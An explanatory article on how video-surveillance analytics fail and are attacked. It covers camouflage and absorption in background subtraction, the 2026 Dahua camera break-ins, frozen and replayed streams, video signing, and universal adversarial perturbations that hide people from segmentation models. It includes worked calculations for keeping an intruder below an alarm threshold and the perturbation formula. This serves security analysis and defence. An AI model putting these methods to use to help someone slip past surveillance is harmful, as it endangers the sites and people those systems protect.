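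*Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* (2015), a review, lists three conditions for background subtraction to work well: a fixed camera, constant illumination and a static background. Outdoor sites rarely meet more than the first. Anyone who knows the site can exploit this by waiting for poor light or wearing dark clothes, without access to the model or any calculation.

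There appears to be no published gradient-based attack on a background-subtraction network. The closest recent work, *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026), attacks models that follow a chosen object through a video. The result doesn't carry over directly because those models store a memory of the object, whereas background subtraction models the scene without it.

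The lack of published attacks is weak evidence of safety. Learned foreground networks have gradients like any other network, and *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) showed that small perturbations can make a semantic network mislabel whole regions of an image. The classical threshold test is harder to fool in one respect, because an attacker who wanted to hide the pale suitcase in a single frame would have to change each of its pixels by at least 70 grey levels, which amounts to erasing it from the image. A learned network offers no such guarantee, since many faint changes can combine to change its output.

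### What depends on the mask

An intrusion rule may count the foreground pixels inside a zone and raise an alarm when the count reaches a limit. Absorption seldom matters here, because the alarm usually comes within a second of a person entering the zone. Camouflage matters more, since it can keep the count below the limit from the start.

Absorption is a far greater problem for abandoned-object alarms. A rule that reports objects left for 60 seconds will never fire if the suitcase leaves the mask after 4.8 seconds. Ghimire and Lee (2025), in *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image*, used absorption to detect stationary objects by keeping two backgrounds with different learning rates. With rates of 0.01 and 0.001, for example, the suitcase would leave the fast mask after 4.8 seconds and the slow one after about 48. Between those times, the system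 can report it as something that arrived recently and has stopped moving. Ghimire and Lee then compared the picture of the object with later frames to check that it was still there, even when passers-by briefly covered it. The technique can also detect illegally parked cars.

To count and track objects, the software must group neighbouring foreground pixels into regions and treat each region as one object. In a ten-minute test, Stauffer and Grimson's system tracked all 33 cars and 34 people who entered the scene, but it twice mistook two touching people for one because their pixels formed a single region. A lamp post or a patch of camouflage can cause the opposite error by splitting one person into two regions. Such errors affect applications listed by Bouwmans and Garcia-Garcia, including counts of traffic, free parking spaces and ships using a harbour.

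### Privacy masks that expose people

In privacy masking, the software blurs or covers everything the mask labels as foreground, so that staff can follow what happens without seeing who is there. If the mask misses a person, that person stays visible to staff, whereas the same error in an alarm system would keep the person from triggering an alarm.

AXIS Live Privacy Shield is an application that can run on cameras from the Swedish manufacturer Axis. Its motion-based mode covers anything that differs from a background scene. A setting called background merge time determines how long an object must stay still before the application treats it as background and uncovers it. Axis recommends a long merge time for meeting rooms, where people sit still, and a short one for factories, where each moved crate leaves unwanted masks at both its old and new positions. These recommendations conflict in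 a busy meeting room with movable chairs. Axis also tells installers to make sure nobody is in view when they start the application, and warns that it may miss someone dressed in white in a snowstorm or in black on dark pavement.

In a similar function from Genetec, a Canadian supplier of security software, the period for relearning the background is 200 seconds by default and 1,000 at most (*Configuring privacy protection advanced settings*, 2023). The company advises setting it 50% longer than people are likely to stand still. By that rule, the default suits pauses of up to 133 seconds and the maximum suits pauses of about 11 minutes, so a guard or receptionist who sits still for 15 minutes would exceed even the longer limit.

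Too much masking can also be dangerous. Genetec's *Performance impact of lighting effects and background motion on Privacy Protector* (2023) warns that the software also pixelates fire and heavy smoke, and strongly recommends turning it off during a fire alarm. According to Genetec's *Best practices for privacy protection* (2023), when a motorised camera turns to a new view, the software pixelates some or all of the picture until it has learned the new background. Until then, this error protects privacy but leaves the operator with little to see.

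### Where detectors have taken over

In March 2020, Security Informed (2020), a trade publication, described AXIS Live Privacy Shield only as a comparison between the live view and a set background. By 2026 Axis was advertising it mainly for AI-based masking, which recognises people, faces or licence plates and can cover them whether or not they move. This removes the merge-time problem, but Axis warns that the AI-based mode may not fully cover people who appear at fewer than 100 pixels per metre and can miss reflections. It also needs people to be roughly upright and not hidden behind foliage or fences. Axis still recommends the motion-based mode for indoor sites with strict privacy requirements and stable light, and its February 2026 manual keeps the merge-time setting.

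Detectors have replaced masks more fully for alarms. AXIS Object Analytics, which runs on Axis cameras, classifies moving objects as humans or vehicles and checks whether they enter an area, cross a line or stay too long. According to its March 2026 manual, the software represents a person's position as a single point at the feet, so it decides whether someone is inside a zone without counting pixels. A person must be at least 4% of the picture's height, and Axis recommends 8% to reduce missed detections. The walker in the fenced yard, 60 pixels tall in a picture 720 pixels high, would only just meet the recommendation.

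Such a detector ignores most shadows and branches, which is its main advantage over background subtraction. But it can also ignore anything outside its classes. The same application therefore offers separate rules for any moving object, along with filters that ignore small, short-lived or swaying objects. Axis warns that these filters can also remove important objects.

The older technique is also still used in newer products. Axis cameras can send other software a rectangle around each object from Object Analytics, and a polygon with many points that follows the object's outline from the motion tracker. Axis' *Fusion tracker* describes a module that combines the output of an object detector and the motion tracker, and adds radar on cameras that support it. If an attack fools only the detector, the system might therefore still track something moving. Whether that track raises an alarm depends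 on whether the site's rule requires a recognised person.

### An intrusion rule in numbers

Errors in a segmentation mask can cause missed or false alarms, as a hypothetical example illustrates. A camera films a closed yard at 25 frames a second, and a model segments each frame. An intruder covers 3,000 pixels. The system raises an alarm when at least 500 pixels inside the zone are labeled "person" for 10 consecutive frames (0.4 seconds).

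To stay below the limit, an attack must remove at least 2,501 of the intruder's 3,000 pixels, or 83% of the body. If it removes 1,800, the mask's IoU with the correct one falls to 40%, which would look like a serious failure in a table of results, but the remaining 1,200 pixels still set off the alarm. An attack that leaves 499 pixels reduces the IoU to just under 17% and prevents the alarm.

The timing of the errors matters as much as their size. If the mask misses the intruder in every tenth frame and is perfect in the other nine, the average IoU is 90%, but the count never reaches ten and the alarm never sounds. Random errors are much less useful to an intruder. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of failing, it takes about 19 frames on average to get ten good ones in a row, so the alarm sounds after roughly three quarters of a second. Even if half of all frames fail at random,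 the alarm still sounds after 82 seconds on average. A site could make the rule harder to evade by requiring, say, 10 good frames out of any 15, but this would cause more false alarms.

Faking an intruder takes less, since an attacker only has to produce 500 false "person" pixels in an empty zone, a sixth of the number a body covers, and keep them there for 0.4 seconds.

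## Hijacked cameras and frozen video

An intrusion rule that works as designed can still miss an intruder if the frames it receives don't show the current state of the yard. An attacker with access to the stream can replace the frames, and even without access may be able to delay them. Hackers took over thousands of surveillance cameras in 2026. In the best-documented cases, they watched or copied video and changed camera settings, but there is no evidence that they forged images or deceived a vision model.

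### 14,530 cameras in five weeks

Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, a single operator broke into about 14,530 cameras and related devices that use technology from Dahua, a large Chinese manufacturer. The security company Hunt.io reconstructed the campaign in *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026) from 2,616 files that the operator had left on a publicly readable server. The largest single batch came from Internet providers in Mexico and Vietnam, but most of the break-ins that Hunt.io could confirm and locate were in Ukraine and Russia.

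The operator guessed the passwords of 12,324 devices, or 85% of the total. Each guess had little chance of success, but the campaign grew large because software could try so many addresses. In one evening, the operator tried the same list of about 55,000 addresses three times. The first attempt opened no devices, the second opened 0.044%, and the third opened 0.38%, or roughly 200. Choosing a password other than the factory default did not always keep the operator out. A few such passwords each worked on ten or eleven devices, probably because one installer had given many customers the same one.

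Another 1,923 cameras had flaws that let the operator log in as administrator without a valid password. Dahua had released a fix in October 2021, so these cameras had gone almost five years without it. The operator added an extra account to each camera. This account remains after the administrator's password is changed and, on most versions of the camera's software, after a factory reset.

The operator reached the last 283 cameras through Dahua's cloud relay. Home and office routers usually block incoming connections, so Dahua runs a service that connects an owner's phone to a camera by its serial number. The operator generated likely serial numbers and tried them. According to a comment in the operator's code, 89.4% of the working numbers led to a device that required no login. Dahua pointed out that reaching a camera through the relay isn't the same as controlling it, which still requires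 a valid login or one of the old flaws.

The operator's software took still pictures from the cameras, discarded those that were both dark and featureless, and posted the rest to a Telegram channel along with the stolen logins. It also packaged the logins for import into Dahua's program for managing large numbers of cameras. Hunt.io concluded, with moderate confidence, that the operator meant to pass the access to someone else. *Operation CameraSwarm* contains no evidence that the operator altered video or had any interest in the software that analyses it.

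Other intruders have broken into camera systems only to use their computers. Huntress' *GeoVision Camera Software Abused to Deploy XMRig Cryptominer* describes attackers who used exposed camera software at 13 organisations to install a program that mines cryptocurrency. But an attacker who controls the machine that receives the video may also be able to replace the video.

### Changed settings in Ukraine

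In October 2026, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, warned that hackers had broken into Dahua cameras and recorders, changed their settings and created new accounts. It did not say how many devices were affected, when the attacks happened or who was responsible (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*). The methods resembled those of the summer campaign. The attackers appeared to guess serial numbers, then try weak passwords or the flaws from 2021. It is unclear whether these attacks are connected to that campaign.

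In January 2024, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras on residential buildings in Kyiv to observe air defences and critical infrastructure, changing the cameras' viewing angles and streaming the footage to YouTube. Antoniuk adds that the SBU has identified and secured about 40,000 cameras since the full-scale invasion of 2022.

The purpose in Kyiv was spying, but turning a camera would also disrupt any automated analysis of its video. The polygon that marks an intrusion zone stays in the same place on the picture when the camera moves, so a zone that covered a gate might now cover a wall, and someone climbing the gate would not set off the alarm. Background subtraction would mark much of the new view as foreground until it had learned the scene. Every frame would still be genuine and live, so a check for forged video would find nothing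 wrong. Software can detect the change by comparing the current view with a stored reference picture, though it has to tolerate parked cars, snow and nightfall.

### A stolen Flock camera

Flock Safety is an American company whose roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles so that police can search for them by licence plate. *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) describes how a group took down one of these cameras, copied nearly all its data and recovered an encryption key. According to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026), the key was in an unencrypted part of the storage and unlocked another part that held much of the recorded media. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed locked.

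TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the unlocked media included 27,321 video clips of one or two seconds each, and that logs covering about 21 days recorded roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. It also notes that the hackers needed the physical camera and did not break into Flock's cloud network. Flock replied that removing its cameras is illegal and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. The company had made a similar point about physical access in 2025, when the researcher Jon Gaines documented flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Flock camera.

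Getting physical access to a device on a pole beside a public road is not very hard. An attacker can also learn from the copied software how the first part of the pipeline works. The camera detects people, vehicles, bicycles and plates, then selects and crops useful frames, and Flock's servers appear to read the plates. The plate detector sometimes mistook bumper stickers for plates, and in one case it mistook an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag for one. Someone with a working copy of the detector could search for such mistakes, and could mount a white-box attack if the copy includes the model's parameters. But none of the accounts describes anyone trying this, or altering Flock's video or records.

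Earlier, in December 2025, researchers found live feeds from some Flock cameras that anyone could open without a username or password (404 Media, *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet*). Strangers could watch playgrounds and car parks, but this is not evidence that they could alter the video.

### Scoring a frame by how well a network predicted it

Attackers can interfere with video analysis without breaking into a camera. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) disrupted a camera's Wi-Fi connection and studied how the damaged video would affect software that looks for unusual events.

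Two of the three detectors tested score each frame by comparing it with a neural network's prediction. Developers train the network on normal footage only, so it learns to predict the next frame from the preceding ones. People strolling across a campus move much like those in the training footage, so the network predicts them well. It predicts a sudden sprint less well, and the larger error marks the frame as anomalous.

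The usual measure of the match is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the highest possible pixel value, and MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual pixels. A good prediction gives a high PSNR, and a drop suggests an anomaly.

Speeding up the video can lower the PSNR even when the person in the fenced yard does nothing unusual. Suppose this walker appears as a solid rectangle 24 pixels wide and 60 high, differs from the gravel by 100 grey levels, and moves two pixels per frame. The network predicts the walk perfectly, and camera noise alone produces an MSE of 1, so the PSNR is 48.1 decibels. If the video then plays at triple speed, the walker moves six pixels per frame while the network still predicts two, so it misplaces a strip four pixels wide at the front of the body and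 another at the back. Those 480 pixels are each wrong by 100 grey levels, which adds 5.2 to the MSE of a 1280 × 720 frame and lowers the PSNR to 40.2 decibels.

Slowed video has a less regular effect. The picture stalls and then moves on, and the network can be wrong at each change of pace, so the PSNR repeatedly drops and recovers.

A frozen picture is the easiest to predict because each frame is identical to the last, including the camera noise. The PSNR therefore stays steady whatever happens in front of the camera, and the detector does not raise an alarm.

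### From a Wi-Fi fault to a benchmark

Mumcu and colleagues connected a consumer security camera to a phone app over Wi-Fi and disrupted the link in two ways. They used a deauthentication attack, which sends messages that make devices disconnect from the network. They also restricted the camera's bandwidth, which gave the attacker finer control and could be mistaken for a poor connection.

When bandwidth was too low, the video slowed down and the camera switched to a lower resolution. If the camera lost its connection, the picture froze, and stronger attacks froze it for longer. Once the connection returned, the video fast-forwarded to catch up.

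The researchers then imitated these effects on recorded footage from two standard collections, CUHK Avenue and ShanghaiTech Campus, instead of attacking a camera connected to a live anomaly detector. Each simulated attack began at a random moment, slowed the video for a third of the attack's duration, froze it for a sixth and fast-forwarded it for the remaining half. The longest attack lasted 500 frames, or about 17 seconds, including a freeze of just under three seconds.

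They measured the damage by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of anomalous frames a detector catches against the share of normal frames it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a random anomalous frame gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. If two anomalous frames score 0.9 and 0.6 and two normal frames score 0.7 and 0.2, the anomalous frame scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

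| Detector and footage | Original video | Slowed, frozen and fast-forwarded | One frame repeated in every ten | Two frames repeated in every ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFPN, Avenue | 0.85 | 0.684 | 0.81 | 0.795 |
| FFPN, ShanghaiTech | 0.728 | 0.55 | not tested | not tested |
| MNAD, Avenue | 0.885 | 0.74 | 0.831 | 0.819 |
| MOVAD, Avenue | 0.887 | 0.77 | not tested | not tested |

The share of pairs that FFPN put in the wrong order on Avenue rose from 15% to almost 32%. On ShanghaiTech, its performance fell to little better than guessing. FFPN was largely robust to low resolution.

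The last two columns of the table describe an attacker who already has stream access and repeats individual frames. Each repeat lasts a few hundredths of a second, too short for a viewer to notice, but a moving person appears to stop and then jump. The PSNR dropped often enough that such a system might raise false alarms constantly. The AUC fell less than under the cruder disruption, so the attacker gives up some effect to stay hidden.

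These results probably overstate the effect on a camera that runs all day. The test clips with plotted scores last roughly 900 to 1,200 frames, so a 500-frame disruption fills about half of one. The same 17 seconds would hardly change an AUC calculated over 24 hours, although they could still produce a false alarm or coincide with a burglary. AUC also doesn't measure how many alarms an operator would receive, because that depends on the threshold the site chooses.

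The detectors were among the leading ones in 2022, and newer models may do better. The problem is likely to affect any software that relies on normal speed, including simple trackers. The walker's boxes in successive frames have an IoU of 85% at normal speed and 60% at triple speed. If the picture freezes for three seconds and then jumps to the present, the walker is 180 pixels further on. The boxes no longer overlap, so a tracker that relies on IoU would treat the walker as a new person. The change of speed would not affect an object detector that examines each frame separately, but the detector would also miss anything that happened during the freeze.

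### Hiding an event behind a freeze

To test whether a freeze could conceal an event, Mumcu and colleagues took one clip from Avenue in which the original video produced a clear drop in PSNR. When they placed a freeze three times the length of the slowed part over the anomaly, the drop disappeared.

This is a demonstration on a single clip, and the researchers knew exactly when the anomaly would occur. A burglar would have to start the disruption before entering the view and keep it going until after leaving. The picture would also have to freeze at a harmless moment. If it froze with the burglar inside an intrusion zone, an ordinary rule that counts "person" pixels would keep detecting a person there.

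Another difficulty is that, in the camera tests, the video fast-forwarded once the attack ended and the connection returned. Fast-forwarding lowers the PSNR, so the detector might raise an alarm just after the burglar had gone. Some of the missing footage might also play at high speed, and a camera with its own memory card may hold all of it. The freeze could therefore delay a guard long enough to matter without destroying the evidence.

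A long freeze also causes problems for background subtraction, because the software keeps updating its background from the frozen picture and doesn't adapt to the changing light outside. If the freeze lasts through dusk, the returning video may differ from the stored background almost everywhere, as it does after a sudden change of light.

### Replayed and substituted video

A frozen image can look suspicious, especially if the scene normally contains swaying trees or passing traffic. An attacker with access to the stream can instead replay an earlier recording of the empty yard. The trees move as usual, and the detector and the operator correctly conclude that the footage shows no people, but the footage isn't live. Replayed footage can also make an event appear to be happening when it isn't.

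A more accurate vision model does not protect against replay. The attacker might replace the live video with old footage in the camera, on the network if the stream is unprotected, or on the recorder. Replacing it in the camera deceives everyone, but if only the analysis server's copy is replaced, an operator watching the original stream can still see the intruder.

A replayed recording has to match the current scene. Shadows point the wrong way if it was made at a different time of day, and puddles or parked cars may appear or vanish when it replaces the live video. A short loop also repeats exactly, while live video has random noise that differs from frame to frame. Software can store a compact fingerprint of each frame and search for repeats, but an attacker can add fresh noise or use a recording too long to repeat. Adding an adversarial perturbation to the live stream avoids the mismatch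 in shadows and weather, but the attacker then has to fool the model as well.

### Detecting a frozen or delayed stream

The simplest freeze detector checks whether new frames are arriving. If the camera loses its network connection, the receiver can raise a fault as soon as the frames stop, even if an app leaves the last picture on the screen. A second check compares successive frames to detect whether someone is sending the same picture repeatedly. Compression complicates this comparison, because an encoder may copy unchanged parts of a quiet scene from one frame to the next and remove much of the noise.

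Both checks need a waiting time before they report a fault. A system that waits three seconds would miss the standard freeze in the 2022 experiment, which lasted 2.8 seconds. With a shorter wait, it would react to ordinary connection problems. If each of 300 cameras had three brief interruptions a day, operators would receive 900 fault messages daily. Mumcu and colleagues regard a network attack as almost indistinguishable from an ordinary fault. A site can still respond to both in the same way, by sending someone to look or switching to a second camera whenever a camera at an important entrance stops delivering new images.

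Timestamps help against replay because the camera attaches the time to each frame and the receiver rejects frames that are too old. A receiver that allows two seconds for normal network delay would reject yesterday's recording but not video delayed by one second. The timestamps must also be protected from tampering, because an attacker who can alter the stream could otherwise rewrite them. A clock printed in the corner of the picture can be altered like any other part of the image.

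### Signed video

Signing video lets the receiver detect changes to the picture or its recorded time. The camera holds a secret signing key, preferably in a chip that never releases it. For each short group of frames, the camera calculates a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the video changes. It combines the hash with the time, a sequence number and the hash of the previous group, then signs the result. The receiver checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If a frame is altered, its group no longer matches the signed hash, and a missing group leaves a gap in the sequence numbers.

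The signature alone doesn't stop a replay, because the camera's signature on yesterday's video remains valid today. The receiver must also compare the signed time with its own clock. An attacker who controls the camera's clock can defeat that check by setting it a day ahead, recording an empty yard, and replaying the video tomorrow. A stronger method is for the receiver to send a new random number every few seconds, which the camera must include in its next signature. Video recorded earlier then fails the check because the attacker couldn't have known the number in advance.

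The timing of the signature check also matters. If a signed group of frames covers one second of video, the receiver can't verify the first frame until the rest have arrived, so the alarm has to wait or work with unverified frames. Reducing the resolution or compressing the video again breaks the signature, so a server must check the original before making a smaller copy for the vision model. Some owners may check signatures only when they export footage as evidence. They could then discover a forgery after a burglary, but the alarm would already have accepted it.

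Signing also depends on the security of the camera and its keys. Malicious software inside a camera might use the chip to sign false frames without learning the key. If the key is in ordinary storage, a thief may be able to copy it, as the hackers copied the encryption key from the Flock camera. Manufacturers usually use certificates, digital documents that link a key to a device, to establish which public keys the receiver should trust. Dahua's *DHCC-SA-202606-001* (2026) discloses a flaw that could let an attacker obtain the root certificate of some products and issue fraudulent certificates to computers that trust it. The advisory doesn't concern signed video specifically, but a verification system that relied on such a root would have the same weakness.

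A camera will still sign its video if someone turns it to face a wall or holds a photograph in front of the lens, so a signature does not prove that the video shows the intended scene. Owners can partly test for this by switching on a lamp at an unpredictable moment and checking that the picture brightens as it should.

### Wired connections

Connecting a camera by cable removes the Wi-Fi link that the deauthentication attack targets. Owners who need wireless cameras can use newer Wi-Fi equipment that authenticates disconnection messages, so an outsider's forged messages have no effect. Radio jamming can still block the wireless signal.

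A wired network doesn't stop every attack in the 2022 experiment. The tool that restricted the camera's bandwidth impersonated other devices on the local network, and an attacker with access to a wired network can do the same unless its switches block such impersonation.

Cables would not have protected the Dahua cameras either, because the operator reached them across the Internet, in some cases through a cloud relay designed to pass through routers. Owners could have prevented most of those break-ins by setting unique passwords, updating the software and disabling the relay. These measures also support video signing, because they make it harder for an intruder to take over the camera that produces the signatures.

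## Making the software see an empty scene

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) proposed that an attacker who can alter a camera's video could add the same faint pattern to every frame instead of replacing the footage. A segmentation model would then output the mask of the empty scene whatever happened in front of the camera. In their example, software monitoring a jewellery shop through a fixed camera would keep reporting an empty shop while burglars robbed it. They tested the idea on street photographs taken from cars, and it worked well against the model they had computed the pattern for.

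### Choosing the false mask

The attacker first decides which mask the model should output. A static target is one fixed mask. The attacker saves the model's output at a quiet moment *t*₀ and uses it as the target for every later frame:

target(t) = mask(*t*₀) for all t > *t*₀

A fixed target suits a camera that never moves. It soon looks wrong if the camera moves or if the scene contains ordinary activity that should stay in the mask. The attacker can then use a dynamic target, which is the model's normal mask for each frame with one class, such as persons, removed. Each removed pixel takes the label of the nearest pixel that was not a person. For example, the pixels of a pedestrian standing in front of a wall are labelled as pavement around the shoes and as wall around the shoulders.

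Both targets come from the model's own output. The attacker therefore needs no hand-labelled images, but does need to run the model.

### From the mask to the perturbation

An image classifier gives one answer per image, while a mask of 1024 × 512 pixels contains 524,288 answers. Metzen and colleagues averaged the loss over all *N* pixels:

*J*(*x*, target) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*)ᵢ, targetᵢ)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target label at pixel *i*. If the attacker wants "road" at a pixel and the model assigns road a probability of 5%, that pixel adds 3.0 to the sum; at 90%, it adds 0.1. This attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, whereas the fast gradient sign method raises the loss for the correct label.

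The model uses overlapping parts of the image to label neighbouring pixels, so a change that switches one pixel's label to road may switch the next one's back to person. To reduce this interference, the attack ignores any pixel that already has its target label with a confidence above 75%.

A plain average also works badly for hiding people, because they cover so little of the picture. The intruder in the earlier alarm example covers 3,000 of 921,600 pixels, or 0.3%, so the attack could achieve a low average loss by leaving the mask as it is. Metzen and colleagues therefore added a weight *ω*:

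*J*ω = (1/*N*) [*ω* Σ(person pixels) ℓ + (1 − *ω*) Σ(other pixels) ℓ]

All pixels count equally at *ω* = 0.5. At *ω* = 0.9999, the value used in most of the tests, a person pixel counts 9,999 times as much as a non-person pixel. The intruder's 3,000 pixels then account for 97% of the total weight.

The attacker then builds the perturbation Ξ in small steps:

Ξ₀ = 0

Ξₙ₊₁ = Clipε{Ξₙ − *α* · sign((1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ₓ *J*ω(*x*ₖ + Ξₙ, targetₖ))}

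In each round, the computer adds the current perturbation to each of *m* training images and calculates how changing each pixel value would affect the loss. It averages these gradients over the images and moves each value of the perturbation by *α*, one grey level, in the direction that lowers the average loss. The clipping step then pulls any value beyond the limit *ε* back to that limit. Metzen and colleagues ran 60 rounds, usually with *ε* = 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. People notice a perturbation of this size only on closer inspection.

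With a single training image, this procedure produces a perturbation for that image alone. Averaging over many images makes the perturbation universal, because changes that help on one image and hurt on another largely cancel out. The static attack used 2,975 images, so its 60 rounds took about 178,500 gradient calculations, which an attacker would complete before the robbery.

A pattern with as many values as the image, about 1.6 million, can also fit details found only in the training images. For the dynamic target, Metzen and colleagues reduced this risk by computing a tile of 512 × 512 pixels and repeating it across the image, which halves the number of values.

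### Results on street scenes

Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, an early encoder-decoder network for segmentation. They trained it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with the images reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels. On 500 validation images not used to train the network or the attack, the network reached a mean IoU of 64.8% across 19 classes. They then added the perturbations to these images.

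| Limit *ε*, in grey levels | Static target: pixels that match it | Dynamic target: person pixels hidden | Dynamic target: other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The researchers chose the mask of an arbitrary street in Mönchengladbach as the static target. When they added the pattern to photographs of entirely different places, the network output a mask close to that of the street. The pattern resembled the target, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target had buildings and fences. Given the pattern alone, the network again produced a mask much like the target.

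The researchers did not report how well the masks matched the target before the attack, so the static results lack a baseline. Street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so two unrelated masks agree on many pixels by chance. If they agreed on half, for instance, the 60.9% at *ε* = 2 would be a gain of only about 11 points.

On a fixed camera this measure would be almost useless. The correct mask of the yard with an intruder in it already matches the mask of the empty yard at 99.7% of pixels, since only the 3,000 person pixels differ. An attack that achieved 91% agreement would have made the match worse, and might or might not have removed the intruder. The useful measure here is the number of person pixels that remain. Hiding one person in an otherwise correct mask is probably easier than turning one street into another, as Metzen and colleagues suggest when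 they call their own test the more challenging case.

The dynamic experiment does count them, as a share of the pixels the model labelled "person" before the attack. At *ε* = 10 the attack hid all of them on the training images and 92% on the validation images, so the remaining failures came mostly from fitting the training images too closely. The masks also looked patchy enough that a person examining them would probably have been suspicious.

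Much of the damage to the background comes from using one pattern for every image. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, an earlier paper by the same group, used a separate perturbation for each image. This hid over 85% of person pixels while preserving over 97% of the rest, at about the same *ε* and with far fewer steps. Most of the effect came from the noise on the people themselves, since the attack still hid a majority of the person pixels after the researchers deleted the noise everywhere else.

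### Would the alarm still sound?

The intrusion rule in the earlier example needs 500 "person" pixels in the zone for ten consecutive frames. If the attack hides 92% of the intruder's 3,000 pixels, 240 remain and the alarm stays silent. At *ε* = 5 it hides 81%, which leaves 570 pixels, and the alarm sounds. The choice of *ω* makes a similar difference:

| Weight *ω* (at *ε* = 10) | Person pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved | Left of a 3,000-pixel intruder | Alarm |
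|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41% | 96% | 1,770 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% | 900 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% | 510 | Yes, just |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% | 360 | No |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% | 240 | No |

These sums apply an average to every person, but the share hidden can vary from person to person. Suppose ten people cover 3,000 pixels each. If the attack hides nine of them completely and only 20% of the tenth, it hides 27,600 of 30,000 pixels, or 92%. The tenth person still has 2,400 pixels in the mask and sets off the alarm. An attack that hid exactly 92% of each person would get the same score but set off no alarm. Metzen and colleagues do not report how the hidden pixels were distributed among people, so a burglar couldn't tell from the 92% which case to expect.

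The result also concerns single photographs. In video, a person looks much the same from one frame to the next, so an attack that fails on one frame will probably fail on the following ones too, and ten failures in a row trigger the alarm. Some later work measures attacks over time. Shen and colleagues, for example, count a frame as collapsed when the model's score falls to half its normal value or less, and report how soon the first frame collapses and what share of frames do. These measures are closer to what a burglar needs to know, but halving the score would not be enough here, because it could leave the intruder with about 1,500 pixels, three times what the rule requires.

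### Why attack the mask?

The argument for targeting masks is that a fixed camera view lets an attacker prepare a plausible false mask in advance, the attacker can change one part of a mask and leave the rest intact, and later stages of the pipeline accept the mask as correct.

The premise about the fixed view holds best in places that should be empty. The mask of a closed yard at midnight will still look correct at three in the morning, and an attacker without access to the model's output could probably produce a similar mask with a public segmentation model. In a shop at noon, an empty mask would contradict the till receipts and the picture on the monitor, so the attacker would need the dynamic target. This removes customers along with robbers unless the attack can single out individuals.

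The universal attack is imprecise when it edits one part of a mask. It changed 14% of the pixels it was supposed to leave alone, which in a 1280 × 720 frame would be about 129,000 pixels, or 43 times the area of the intruder. These changes matter if someone looks at the mask or if other rules use it, for instance to check that a gate is closed. A rule that only counts "person" pixels would not react to a wall labelled as a fence. An attacker can also try to edit a detector's output selectively, by deleting one box. Masks are in some ways harder to edit, because the attacker has to fill the gap with believable labels.

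There is good evidence that many pipelines rely on the foreground mask. Bouwmans and Garcia-Garcia call the separation of foreground from background the fundamental step in many surveillance applications. *Video Segmentation via Diffusion Bases* (2013) describes the usual process, in which the system ignores background pixels and passes only foreground pixels on for identification or tracking. In such a system, an intruder left out of the mask would not reach any later stage.

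But this trust depends on the product. The college system used masks only for privacy, so removing someone from the mask would leave the alarm working and show the operator that person unblurred. The premise applies to fewer alarm systems as they replace masks with detectors.

### Why not just replay old video?

Anyone who can add a pattern to the video stream could also replace the stream with an old recording of the empty yard, which requires none of this computation.

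The perturbation leaves the live picture almost unchanged, altering it by at most ten grey levels, so it avoids the mismatched shadows and repeated frames that can expose a replay. Signed video doesn't protect against the attack if the attacker adds the perturbation on the analysis server after the software has verified the camera's signature.

However, an operator watching the video can still see the burglar. The attack therefore suits sites where people look at a camera only after an alarm, which is common when one operator has dozens of cameras. It also leaves a clear recording of the crime for the police. An attacker who fears a watching operator would do better with a replay.

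The method of Metzen and colleagues has even less advantage over replaying old footage if the attacker can replace the model's copy of the video without changing the operator's, because the operator's monitor then stays live during a replay too. The method has an advantage mainly when the model and the operator share one stream, or when the system checks that the model's copy is current.

### What the attacker has to know

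Metzen and colleagues assumed white-box access to the model and noted that their method requires precise control of the digital image. They did not test it in the physical world. If an attacker changes the video before it reaches an encoder, compression may also remove part of the pattern, because it discards faint detail.

The researchers' own transfer test shows how much the white-box assumption matters. They added the static pattern computed for FCN-8s to images for PSPNet, a newer segmentation network. PSPNet's IoU with the correct masks fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the *target* mask was only 9.5%, so the attack made PSPNet wrong without making it report the chosen street. In a surveillance system, that could produce a nonsensical mask, which might set off alarms and would be obvious to anyone who looked at it.

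The attacks lost less of their effect when the images changed than when the model did. On CamVid, another collection of street images, the same attacks, without being recomputed, still made the model's output match the static target on 78% of pixels and hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels. An attacker might therefore be able to compute the pattern on footage from elsewhere, provided they use the same model as the surveillance system.

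An attack on one network may fail even on another with the same design. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, trained three identically designed networks from different random starting points. Their targeted attacks succeeded on at least 96% of pixels in the network under attack but rarely worked on the other two. Among the image classifiers they trained for comparison, attacks made for one also worked on the others.

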